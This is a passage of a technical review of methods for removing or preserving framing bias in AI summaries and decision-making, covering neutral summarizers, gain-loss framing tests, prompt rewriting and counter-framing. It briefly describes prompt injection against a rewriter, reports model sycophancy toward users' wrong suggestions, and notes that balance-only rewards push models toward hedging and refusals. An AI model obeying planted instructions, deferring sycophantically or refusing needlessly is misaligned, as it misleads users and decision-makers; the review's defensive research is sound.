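*L* = *L*(summary) + λ*L*(opposite article)

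The number λ sets the weight of the second task. The idea is that a model that must translate in both directions will concentrate on what the two articles share. The method worked best with λ at 0.7 or 1, and at 1.5 the arousal scores of most versions rose. Training in only one direction also did little to lower arousal scores, which were 2.33 or 2.47.

The best version was trained on the pairs of articles with the most words that appeared in only one of the two, a rough sign that the articles covered different facts. Its summaries scored 1.78 for arousal, compared with 2.53 for NeuS's. BLEU, which measures how many of a summary's word sequences also appear in the editors' version, fell from 12.05 to 9.31. A measure of similarity in meaning barely changed (70.50% to 70.19%), so much of the fall in BLEU may come from harmless rewording. People judged the new summaries less biased than NeuS's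 in 53% of comparisons and equally biased in 23%.

One of Bang and colleagues' examples shows what these measures miss. In 2020, police used tear gas on protesters before Trump visited a church near the White House. The left-leaning headline said that officers had fired tear gas on peaceful protesters to clear the way for a "photo op". The right-leaning one said that Trump had paid homage to a church burned in riots. The center headline also mentioned the tear gas, and the editors mentioned the "Dispersal of Protesters". The best model produced "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests." Bang and colleagues count this as a success because it has the essential information and says "protests" instead of "riots". But it leaves out the police action and mentions the fire, so its choice of facts is close to the right-leaning headline's.

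NeutraSum, built by Liu, Luo and colleagues, is designed to place each summary at an equal distance from left and right articles in the model's internal representation of meaning. It also pulls the summary toward the editors' writing. On a variant of the arousal score, in which a language model first picks out the words that express an attitude, NeutraSum scored 1.72, NeuS 1.81 and the editors 1.48. BLEU was almost unchanged. In one case, though, NeutraSum combined neutral phrases from two articles and produced a connection that neither had made. It wrote that President Biden had canceled a trip "amid a partisan divide over federal funding and an extension to the debt ceiling". The right-leaning source had linked the cancellation to talks on infrastructure legislation, and the phrase about the debt ceiling came from the center source, which hadn't mentioned the trip in the passage printed.

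Gupta and colleagues' method, AdvSumm, doesn't refer to politics at all. They treat bias as a failure of generalization, in which small details of the input have too much effect on the output. During training, the encoder, the part of the model that reads, turns the article into a list of numbers *e*. AdvSumm changes these numbers in whichever direction most increases the model's error *L*:

*e*′ = *e* + ε · sign(∂*L*/∂*e*)

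The model must then write the editors' summary from the altered numbers *e*′. The setting ε controls the size of the change. Gupta and colleagues report results for Flan-T5, a model of about the same generation as BART, as ε increases. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the editors' version.

| ε | Arousal | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| 0.001 | 2.75 | 44.38 |
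| 0.01 | 0.84 | 41.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 14.52 |

These results show the trade-off more clearly than any others in these papers. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 removes 74% of the arousal and lowers ROUGE-1 by less than four points. The next increase removes another 0.39 of arousal but lowers ROUGE-1 by more than 26 points.

Even at the recommended setting of 0.01, AdvSumm can add unsupported details and leave out important ones. A center article reported that a gunman had killed two people in a Texas church before a member of its volunteer security team shot him dead. The AdvSumm summary added three wounded people who aren't in the source and left out the volunteer, whose role matters a great deal to people arguing about guns. But the same training made BART less likely to invent a person's nationality from a name, cutting the rate from 5.61% to 1.76%, so reducing one kind of bias can also make a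 summary more accurate.

Developers can guard against empty neutrality by including usefulness in what they reward. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, did this for a model that answers political questions. They found that rewarding balanced language alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusals. A judge therefore scored each answer for how close it came to the midpoint between a prepared left-leaning and a prepared right-leaning answer, and separately for how helpful it was. They multiplied the two:

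reward = (balance) × (helpfulness)

Because the reward multiplies balance by helpfulness, a useless answer gets no reward, however balanced it is. Phan and colleagues tested the model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on matched subjects such as Obama and Reagan. Training raised its score for treating both sides alike in tone and emphasis from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. On the same test, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%. The trained model had an advantage because the judges in training and in the test used the same list of 38 manipulative techniques. For a summarizer, the reward could use a fidelity score instead of helpfulness, so that a summary like "An event took place" would get no reward.

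### Editing single passages

Wikipedia's editors neutralize text every day, usually a phrase at a time. The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus (Pryzant et al., 2020) pairs passages with the versions editors wrote to meet the site's neutrality policy. It comes from 423,823 revisions between 2004 and 2019 and covers biased wording but not missing facts.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this corpus to test whether language models can apply the policy. They first asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium to label passages as neutral or biased. Half the passages were of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models averaged 58%, and the best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Giving the models the text of the policy made no significant difference. People also find bias hard to spot. In an earlier study they cite, crowdworkers asked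 to pick out the biased word in a sentence succeeded only 37% of the time.

The models often flagged strong words regardless of who had used them. When a passage reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 wrongly labeled "hypocrite" as an opinion that the passage stated as fact. A rewriting tool that made the same mistake would remove attributed frames that a careful summary should keep.

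Ashkinaze and colleagues then gave GPT-4 200 biased passages to rewrite and compared its changes with the editors'. They calculated

recall = (words removed by both) / (words removed by editors)

precision = (words removed by both) / (words removed by GPT-4)

GPT-4 removed most of what the editors had removed, but most of what it removed was text the editors had left alone. Averaged over four prompts, its recall was 0.79 and its precision 0.37. The editors removed 2.4 words per passage and added 1.4, not counting common words such as "the", while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. So in a passage of about 30 words, GPT-4 removed roughly four that the editors had kept.

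Many of these changes only improved the grammar or style, but any of them could alter a fact, so somebody has to check them all. In one case an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many changes. In another, the original said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and one of GPT-4's versions said it "claims to treat" them. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is arguably better than the editor's version, "treats", which sounds more certain than the original. But "claims to treat" still adds doubt the writer hadn't expressed, and Wikipedia's policy warns against "claimed" for that reason. A caseworker who received an asylum transcript edited this way might think the applicant had been less sure of his story than he was.

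An instruction to change only what was necessary raised precision but lowered recall. With the simpler of two prompting methods, precision rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and recall fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The tool's owner has to decide which error is worse. High recall may be worth the extra work if a person will review every change, but precision matters more if nobody will.

In a blind comparison, 147 Americans recruited online chose GPT-4's rewrite as more neutral than the editor's about 70% of the time. They usually found it more fluent too, and didn't think it removed more information. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the better grammar influenced the participants. The participants were also ordinary readers judging short passages, so they may not have known which details mattered. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may be much better at following an instruction to make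 minimal edits.

### Keeping the journalist's moral language

Other researchers consider the removal of framing a defect. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) give the example of an article that quotes campaign groups strongly condemning an American climate plan. A summary saying that the groups "criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would leave out the strength of the condemnation, which the journalist had chosen to quote. The milder sentence would probably do better on an arousal score, but Liscio and colleagues object to it because it loses the article's framing.

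The study used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the words that carry a moral judgment. Three language models summarized 60 of these articles in up to 200 words each, using five prompts. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three also supplied a list of moral words to keep, which came from the summarizing model, a smaller model trained on the annotations, or the annotators. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B. The factual score comes from a question-answering test similar to FeQA, and the ratings, from 1 to 5, come from eight experts in media and communication.

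| Prompt | Moral words kept | Factual score | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.85 | 3.76 | 2.83 |
| Request to preserve moral framing | 6.49 | 3.45 | 3.46 |
| List from the summarizing model | 7.31 | 3.77 | 3.67 |
| List from the trained model | 8.75 | 3.70 | 3.96 |
| List from the annotators | 10.02 | 3.72 | 3.71 |

Keeping the moral words barely reduced factual accuracy. The experts rated only 24 articles, so the differences among the last four prompts could be due to chance, but the plain request did significantly worse than all four. Ordinary readers' ratings improved less, from 3.15 for the plain request to 3.40 for the trained model's list.

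The number of moral words a summary kept did not correlate significantly with readers' ratings of it. Summaries written with the annotators' list kept the most moral words but did not get the best ratings. Trying to fit in too many may crowd out the main points. Quotations seem to help. Summaries written with the trained model's list contained 3.4 quotations on average, compared with 1.2 for the plain request, and the experts often mentioned preserved quotations as a strength.

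Asking a model to preserve framing can also lead it to add framing. When the model made its own list of moral words, 23.4% of the points in the experts' comments concerned moral language added to neutral passages, compared with 2.4% when the list came from the trained model. A summary that adds moral language doesn't preserve the source's framing, even if it keeps every moral word in the source.

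### Keeping the author's political stance

In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to preserve an article's political stance in its summary. They ran news articles and their summaries through a classifier that labels a text left, center or right. For the six models they tested, more than half of the summaries got a different label from the article. So did 57% to 61% of the reference summaries in two standard datasets, including the BBC dataset XSum. The classifier's unreliability on short texts must account for a good part of these differences, as it did in Kennedy and colleagues' audit, though people and models may also change an article's politics when they summarize it.

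P3Sum, their system, is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise in place of a summary and refines the whole text over 1,000 steps. At each step the classifier estimates the draft's political label. If *s* is the draft in numerical form, *y* the article's label and *f*(*y*|*s*) the classifier's score for that label, the system makes the adjustment

*s* ← *s* + λ∇*f*(*y*|*s*)

which moves the draft toward wording that the classifier associates with the article's side.

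P3Sum's summaries had the same label as the article for 55.3% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 48.7% for BRIO, the best of the other systems. On two other datasets, its lead was less than two points. Without the classifier's steering, its share on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 39.5%. P3Sum's average ROUGE score was 29.0, compared with 33.2 for BRIO, and its factual accuracy was about the same as other systems'.

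The same classifier was used to steer P3Sum's summaries and to score them, so the score partly measures how well P3Sum learned to produce summaries that this classifier rates well. One example gives reason to doubt the classifier's labels. BRIO's summary of a centrist article about the 2020 election stated that Biden "must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change". The classifier labeled this right-leaning, though few American readers would. P3Sum's summary described differences in how men and women, and white and minority Americans, had voted. The classifier labeled it center, but the summary left out the article's main subject, the difficulties that Biden would face.

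### When to remove a frame and when to keep it

Liu and colleagues argue for keeping the author's stance because a summary that changes it misrepresents the author. For an opinion column, this is hard to dispute. If a columnist calls a tax cut theft and the summary says that she "raises concerns", readers will be wrong about what she thinks. Lee and colleagues argue for removing framing, mainly because slanted news can deepen political polarization and because readers of a news digest want to know what happened, not each newspaper's opinion of it. Both arguments are sound because they concern readers who want to know different things.

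A summarizer given three articles on one event can also identify which facts they share and which details appear in only one. If it has a single article, it can soften the language but can't detect what the writer left out. The writer's loaded words may warn readers that the selection of facts is slanted, so attributing those words is usually safer than removing them.

Keeping the framing has risks too. Liscio and colleagues warn that a summary that preserves moral language may spread stereotypes from the source, and suggest giving readers both a framed and a neutral summary. Liu and colleagues note that anyone could use their method to push summaries toward an extreme instead of the author's position, so they planned to restrict access to the trained model.

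### Representing opinions by their frequency

When the sources are many short opinions, there may be no single author's stance to keep. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried to make summaries reflect how common each opinion is. They drew on research showing that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about "a probability of 30%". Their prompt tells the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a summary that reflects those numbers.

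They tested it on sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets. In a third of the sets the two sides were equal, and in the rest one side had three-quarters of the texts. One of their measures classifies each sentence of a summary by side and compares the shares with those in the source, so that lower is fairer. When they added the counting step to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's score on reviews improved from 30.2 to 25.9. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, got worse, going from 25.5 to 30.0. In one example it ignored the instruction to count and began summarizing at once. (The paper's caption and its text disagree on whether a minus sign means fairer, and these figures follow the text.)

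Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true counts of opinions in the prompt, which suggests that models still miscount or use their counts incorrectly. A separate program could classify and count the opinions, then give the summarizer the totals.

REFER applies the proportional rule for balance, and it needs the categories in advance. If the prompt mentions only positive and negative reviews, a review from a customer who liked the product but found the seller dishonest doesn't fit either category.

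### Gains and costs compared

The table lists each system's gain on its own objective and the change in the nearest available measure of fidelity. BLEU and ROUGE are poor substitutes for fidelity because, in these tests, they compare a summary with a reference summary and not with the source. The rows also aren't comparable with one another. Lee and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both fine-tuned BART on AllSides data as a baseline, but got arousal scores of 2.85 and 2.09, a difference more than twice the improvement NeuS made.

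| System | Aim | Gain | Fidelity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS, against fine-tuned BART | Remove framing | Arousal 2.85 to 2.53 | Factual consistency 58.5% to 46.0% |
| Polarity-minimization loss, against NeuS | Remove framing | Arousal 2.53 to 1.78 | BLEU 12.05 to 9.31 |
| NeutraSum, against NeuS | Remove framing | Arousal (variant score) 1.81 to 1.72 | BLEU 12.05 to 11.99 |
| AdvSumm on Flan-T5, ε = 0.01 | Remove framing | Arousal 3.26 to 0.84 | ROUGE-1 44.8 to 41.1 |
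| GPT-4 on Wikipedia passages | Remove loaded words | Removed 79% of the words editors removed | 63% of its removals were words editors had kept |
| Phan and colleagues' training | Treat both sides alike | Even treatment 20.9% to 61.5% | No source text to be faithful to; helpfulness rose |
| Liscio and colleagues' trained word list | Keep moral framing | Moral words kept 5.85 to 8.75 | Factual score 3.76 to 3.70 |
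| P3Sum, against BRIO | Keep political stance | Same label as source 48.7% to 55.3% | Average ROUGE 33.2 to 29.0 |
| REFER on GPT-4o-mini, reviews | Represent opinions in proportion | Gap from source 30.2 to 25.9 | Not in the main results |

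## Rewriting a text before a model decides on it

Researchers scored most of these systems on the texts they produced. A neutralizing rewrite can also serve as a safeguard when a model makes a decision based on a document. One model rewords the document, and the same model or another decides from the new version. This is worth doing only if wording changes models' decisions and the rewrite removes that effect without making the decisions worse in some other way.

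### How much wording changes a decision

For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a serious matter, such as a medical treatment or a legal settlement. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of no positive financial outcome. Each model had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

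Across seven models and four levels of probability, the gain and loss versions got different answers 32.4% of the time. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the lowest of the seven. Answers switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. In 60% of the changes, the answer was "uncertain" for the gain version and "no" for the loss version. In another 32%, it was "yes" for the gain version and "uncertain" for the loss version. The loss wording therefore usually made the advice one step more cautious, and a test that counted only switches between yes and no would have missed nearly all of the changes.

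The prompts came from fixed templates, so Zhang and colleagues also rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style, keeping the gain or loss wording. They ran three models three times on each version. Answers to the gain and loss versions still differed 34.2% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the templates. Reruns of the same version differed 7.1% of the time. Subtracting that from 34.2%, as in a paired-input test, leaves about 27 percentage points attributable to framing.

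Some of this variation may be reasonable. A user who quotes the chance of failure may be worried about failing, much as a doctor who quotes the death rate may have doubts about a treatment, and a good adviser might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation can be justified when the model doesn't know the user's preferences. That defense is much weaker for a model that decides on loans or benefits, where the same facts should lead to the same result.

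More information might make the wording matter less. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this with choices modeled on the disease problem. Each choice was between a safe option that keeps a third of what is at risk and a gamble on keeping all of it. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

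| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The cards usually narrowed the gap, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points, and GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to the wording with four cards than with none. The smaller gaps are hard to interpret because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. A model could have moved to the safe option for that reason and still been just as sensitive to the wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". It closely resembles the textbook problem, which the models may have seen in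 training.

All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), which found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models' risky choices but had little effect on those of reasoning models. This may not extend to open-ended advice. A model can work out that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, but no calculation settles whether to invest in a friend's startup. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out its reasoning and still changed its answer in more than a fifth of cases.

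Gain and loss wording is equivalence framing. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested framing closer to that found in ordinary documents. (A different Hwang and colleagues showed that the wording of a question can sway LLM judges.) They collected 24,070 scenarios with two options each, such as which patient to treat first or which side should win a US Supreme Court case. After recording a model's choice, they reworded the scenario to favor the option it had rejected. One kind of rewording appealed to values that supported that option, another made its consequences sound immediate and the other option's distant, and a third described it more vividly. The table averages the results for three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and compares them with a plain paraphrase that favored neither side.

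| Rewording | Choices changed by the frame | Choices changed by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 41.1% | 20.3% |
| Time | 30.4% | 19.7% |
| Vividness | 13.3% | 14.6% |

Judging by the paraphrase column, about half of the changes in the first row and two-thirds in the second might have happened with any rewording. Vivid language had no effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

The reworded scenarios were also supposed to keep the facts, but some probably didn't. In one of the paper's examples, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. The time frames changed 78.8% of the Llama model's choices in medical triage, but a triage officer should ask whether a patient needs help right now or in some months. The framing effect is real for values and time, but the raw rates overstate it.

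### Rewriting the input

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (IS SOMETHING YOU MIGHT NEED TOO)*, had a model clean up a user's message before answering it. The method has two steps:

1. Given a message *x*, the model writes a new version *x*′ that keeps the question and the useful context but leaves out the user's opinions.
2. The model answers *x*′ without seeing *x*.

One test of rewriting used LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, on trivia questions with a user's comment added. For example, a user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model agreed that it was Depp. When it first rewrote the message without the comment, it correctly named Keanu Reeves. Over 200 questions, accuracy was 62.8% with the comments, 80.3% after rewriting, and 82.0% on the original questions without comments. Rewriting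 recovered 17.5 of the 19.2 points lost to the comments.

This result depends on how often the users were wrong. Two of the three kinds of comment pointed away from the right answer. When a comment suggested the right answer, the model did better with the comment than without it, and rewriting removed that advantage. For a group of well-informed users, removing every opinion could lower accuracy. Weston and Sukhbaatar also warn that if the rewriter wrongly removes something important, the second step can't recover it. They tried a variant that shows the model both the original and the rewritten text, but the opinion can then still influence the model.

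Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar method called self-help, in which a model rewrites its own prompt to remove cognitive bias. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, compared it with a more elaborate version of their own. Their method checks each sentence of the prompt for bias, names the kind of bias, rewrites the biased sentences, and repeats these steps until the check finds no bias. They tested both methods on questions with two possible answers, after adding one or more misleading sentences such as "Most people think the correct answer is Option B." The table gives average accuracy for six of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

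| Model and subject | No rewriting | Self-help | Lyu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, finance | 61.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 32.3% | 86.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, law | 50.0% | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-3.5, law | 55.8% | 48.3% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, finance | 83.5% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 54.0% | 52.7% | 80.3% |

GPT-4o gained 31 to 55 points from rewriting its prompt alone, and the extra steps added only two to four more. With weaker models, self-help sometimes did worse than no rewriting (last three rows). The extra steps helped most when a prompt contained several misleading sentences. On finance questions with several such sentences, GPT-3.5 answered 1.6% correctly without rewriting, 45.6% with self-help and 84.8% with the longer method.

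These gains are impressive, but the task is easier than removing framing from a news article or a case file, because each bias came from a separate sentence that the rewriter could delete without touching the rest. The main results also omit accuracy on prompts with no misleading sentence, so they don't show how much rewriting hurts accuracy when there is nothing to remove. And some of the added sentences would be worth keeping if they were true. In one, choosing a particular option would bring severe punishment if it proved wrong, while choosing the other would bring none. Lyu and colleagues count this as a trigger for loss aversion, but a doctor or a judge who knew that one error was much worse than the other should take that into account.

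Zhang and colleagues rewrote only the framed fact. Whichever version the user had written, the model received a single sentence with both numbers, for example a 60% chance of success followed by a 40% chance of failure. The rate of differing answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the rewrite turns both versions into the same prompt. Any differences left must come from randomness between runs, and ordinary reruns had a similar rate, 7.1%.

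The test measured whether the advice was consistent, not whether it was good. Because the combined sentence always puts the favorable outcome first, it could make every user's plan sound a little more promising, and comparing gain and loss versions would never reveal this. A tester could check by reversing the two halves. Giving both numbers adds only a few words and loses no facts, so it is the best remedy here for gain and loss framing. But it doesn't cover much else, because emphasis framing has no complementary number to add.

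A neutralizing rewrite has to change the frame itself, such as by giving the other number, removing an opinion or attributing a loaded word to its author. A plain paraphrase is not enough. Zhang and colleagues' conversational versions changed nearly all the words around the probability but kept its framing, and the effect on the models hardly changed. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that paraphrasing may even do harm, since it changed between 11% and 23% of the small models' choices without favoring either option. A company that paraphrased texts before its model decided on them could keep the original frame and introduce new errors.

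### Telling the model to ignore the frame

Adding an instruction takes less work than rewriting the text, but the results are mixed. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to work out both probabilities and not to rely on whether the wording was positive or negative. Differing answers fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, about two-fifths of the reduction they got with the combined sentence.

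In Hwang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to evaluate the options objectively raised the share of choices that changed from 27.6%, averaged over the three models, to 52.0%. A request to reason step by step also raised it, to 58.3% for the Qwen model. Random choices between two options would differ half the time, so rates near 50% suggest that these prompts made the choices erratic, not necessarily that the models followed the frame more closely. Hwang and colleagues note in an appendix that such prompts often shift the models' answers to the unframed scenarios too.

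An instruction's placement can affect how well it works. Hwang and colleagues also tested a general appeal to the model's values. It helped only Qwen when placed at the beginning or end of the user's message. When used as a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, it lowered the rate of changed choices from 28.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 32.3% to 22.0% for Qwen, but made little difference for Mistral.

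Their own remedy, VAlign, combines an instruction of this kind with changes inside the model. While a model reads a scenario, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. Hwang and colleagues find a direction *w* in this space by asking the model what values it bases its decisions on. They find four more directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which *h* moves most when the frame of a scenario changes its timing or vividness. VAlign then replaces *h* with *h*′:

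*h*\* = *h* + α*w*

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σᵢ (*h*\* · *v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ

Both lines leave the text unchanged. The first pushes the model toward its stated values, and α sets how strongly. The second removes any component along the four frame-sensitive directions.

VAlign cut the average share of changed choices from 27.6% to 17.5%, but its effect on accuracy varied widely. On questions about conflicting obligations, the Mistral model's accuracy fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, when the framing was in terms of values, while the Qwen model's rose by 16.5 points, to 71.4%, with time frames. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so a business using a model through another company's service could not apply it.

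### Considering the opposite frame

A model can also counter a frame by imagining its opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, applied this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's stated view. They asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a nudge like "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case." Neither nudge contains any evidence. Their score compares how often a model says yes under each:

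*S* = log₁₀ [P(yes | nudge toward yes) / P(yes | nudge toward no)]

They also add a tiny constant to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model was ten times as likely to answer yes when the user suggested yes.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable. It made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more, and it led Claude Haiku 4.5 to over-correct and contradict them. The counterfactual method instead takes a model through five steps:

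1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Work out what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer while ignoring the user's assumption.
5. Give a final answer.

The prompt includes ten worked examples. For the most confident nudges, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. It had been about 25 times as likely to say yes under one nudge as under the other, and with the method it was almost equally likely under both. The method was less successful with Gemma 3 4B, whose score was still 0.37. Claude Haiku had already tended to resist confident users. With the method its score was −0.37, so it was less than half as likely to say yes when the user suggested yes as under the other nudge.

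A model that always answered yes would score exactly 0, just as a summarizer that always returned the same sentence would be perfectly invariant. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this and found that the models still gave mixed answers. They also found that Claude Sonnet, when using the method, responded to real evidence for or against a claim. They ran this check only on Sonnet, and a model that over-corrects, such as Claude Haiku, would have been a harder test.

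A model may reject the stereotype "men are more rational than women" but accept "women are more emotional than men", though the two make much the same claim. To reduce this inconsistency, *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model answer a question, restate the question in the opposite frame, write itself a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its answer. On a standard test of stereotypes, this reduced framing disparity, the difference in bias between positively and negatively framed questions, by 92% on average across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

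It isn't clear how much of this comes from the opposite frame. Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time, and the table shows the size of the disparity for Llama 3.1 8B, but not its direction.

| Steps included | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Write a guideline, then revise | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Restate in the opposite frame, write a guideline, then revise | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

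Restating the question made a clear difference for disability but very little for gender or race, where the earlier steps had already produced most of the improvement. The test's questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score. However, Lim and colleagues also found improvements on a test of yes-or-no decisions, where a model can't answer "unknown".

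One large advantage of considering the opposite frame, rather than rewriting, is that the model making the decision still has the original text, so no fact is lost because a rewriter mistook it for an opinion. But the model also sees the hostile or loaded wording that a rewriter would have removed, and the method relies on the model to resist it. DeFrame also needs four model calls per question, compared with two for System 2 Attention.

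Rewriting a text in the opposite frame works best when the frame has an obvious opposite. "Certainly" becomes "certainly not", and a 60% chance of success becomes a 40% chance of failure. But a report that treats a rally purely as a matter of free speech has several possible opposites, including public safety, the cost of policing and the feelings of people who live nearby. The model has to pick one, and if the report contains no facts about any of them, it has to draw on general knowledge or make facts up.

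### When the author is hostile

Unlike the writers in these experiments, many people who write such texts in practice stand to gain from the result. A supplier wants the contract, a landlord wants the eviction, and an applicant wants the job. They can steer a decision by wording or by omission, and a rewrite addresses only the wording.

Suppose a city uses a model to screen bids for school buses. One supplier's buses are cheap and run on time, but two of them caught fire last year. For simplicity, assume the model starts with even odds of approving a bid. Low price and punctuality each double the odds, the fires divide them by eight, and promotional language multiplies them by 1.5.

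| What the model reads | Odds of approval | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts in plain language | 2 × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | 33% |
| All three facts in promotional language | 0.75 | 43% |
| Promotional language, fires left out | 6 | 86% |
| The same bid after a perfect neutralizing rewrite | 4 | 80% |

By leaving out the fires and praising its own buses, the supplier raises its chance from 33% to 86%. A perfect rewrite removes 6 of those 52 points. These numbers are invented, and wording could matter more than they suggest, but no rewriter can restore a fact it hasn't been given. Imagining the opposite frame doesn't help either, because the opposite of "98% of our buses arrive on time" is "2% of our buses are late", which doesn't mention the fires.

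A rewriter can at least show what is missing by filling in a fixed form instead of writing free prose. If the form has a field for accidents, the entry for this bid will be "not stated". The model can then treat the missing information as a warning, or the city can ask the bidder. This only works for omissions that somebody foresaw when designing the form. To find other omissions, the city needs a second source, just as the annotators of the Fox News, New York Times and Huffington Post stories could see what one outlet had left out by reading the other two.

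Even for wording, a rewriter protects the city only if it works well. Let *p*(*A*, *w*) be the chance of approval when the supplier includes the facts *A* in the wording *w*. Without a rewriter, the supplier looks for the *A* and *w* that maximize this chance. A perfect rewriter turns every *w* into the same neutral wording *n*, so the supplier can only choose *A*, and its best chance of approval is the maximum of *p*(*A*, *n*). This can't be higher than the maximum without a rewriter, because the supplier could have used *n* then too.

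A real rewriter gives no such guarantee, because its output still depends on what the supplier wrote. Suppose the bid does mention the fires and adds, "Our engineers are confident that these were isolated incidents." A rewriter that cuts the confident tone might produce "The fires were isolated incidents." This presents the supplier's opinion as fact in a neutral voice, which is more persuasive than the supplier's own assurance. If a parent's letter begins "Disgracefully, two of these buses caught fire with children aboard," a rewriter that removes opinions might delete the whole sentence, including the fact that the buses caught fire. Authors who know how the rewriter works will write in a neutral tone, so it will mainly change the words of people who don't know.

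The rewriter also has to read the hostile text, so it is exposed to the same tricks as the model it protects. One of these is prompt injection, in which an author plants instructions in a document for any model that reads it, such as an instruction to copy a certain paragraph word for word. In System 2 Attention and self-help, the same model rewrites the text and makes the decision, so a phrase that misleads it in the first step may well mislead it in the second. When a user's comment suggested a wrong answer, System 2 Attention was still slightly less accurate than the model with no comment, though the comments came from a template and were not meant as attacks. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts could get around DeFrame.

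Average results can be misleading because a hostile author can try more than once. A rewriter that removes the loaded wording from 90% of drafts will look effective in a test, but a supplier who can run 20 different drafts through it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that keeps its loaded wording, assuming the drafts succeed or fail independently. Hwang and colleagues' frames come closer to an attack than the others, since each favored the option that the model had rejected. But the frames followed set rules, and nobody searched for the most effective wording, so a determined author could probably do more damage.

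Finally, the rewriter can add its own framing. When asked to neutralize Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 mostly removed words that human editors had kept, and news assistants added judgments that were not in their sources. A caseworker who does this affects only her own cases, but a rewriter used before every decision affects all of them in the same direction. A paired-input test won't detect framing that the rewriter adds to both versions, because it cancels out in the comparison.

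The city could also have the model decide twice, once from the original bid and once from the rewrite, and send the bid to a person if the two decisions differ. This would catch many bids where the wording had changed the decision or the rewriter had dropped a fact. It would not reveal the fires missing from the bid, since both decisions would rely on the same incomplete information.

### Testing a rewriter by the decisions

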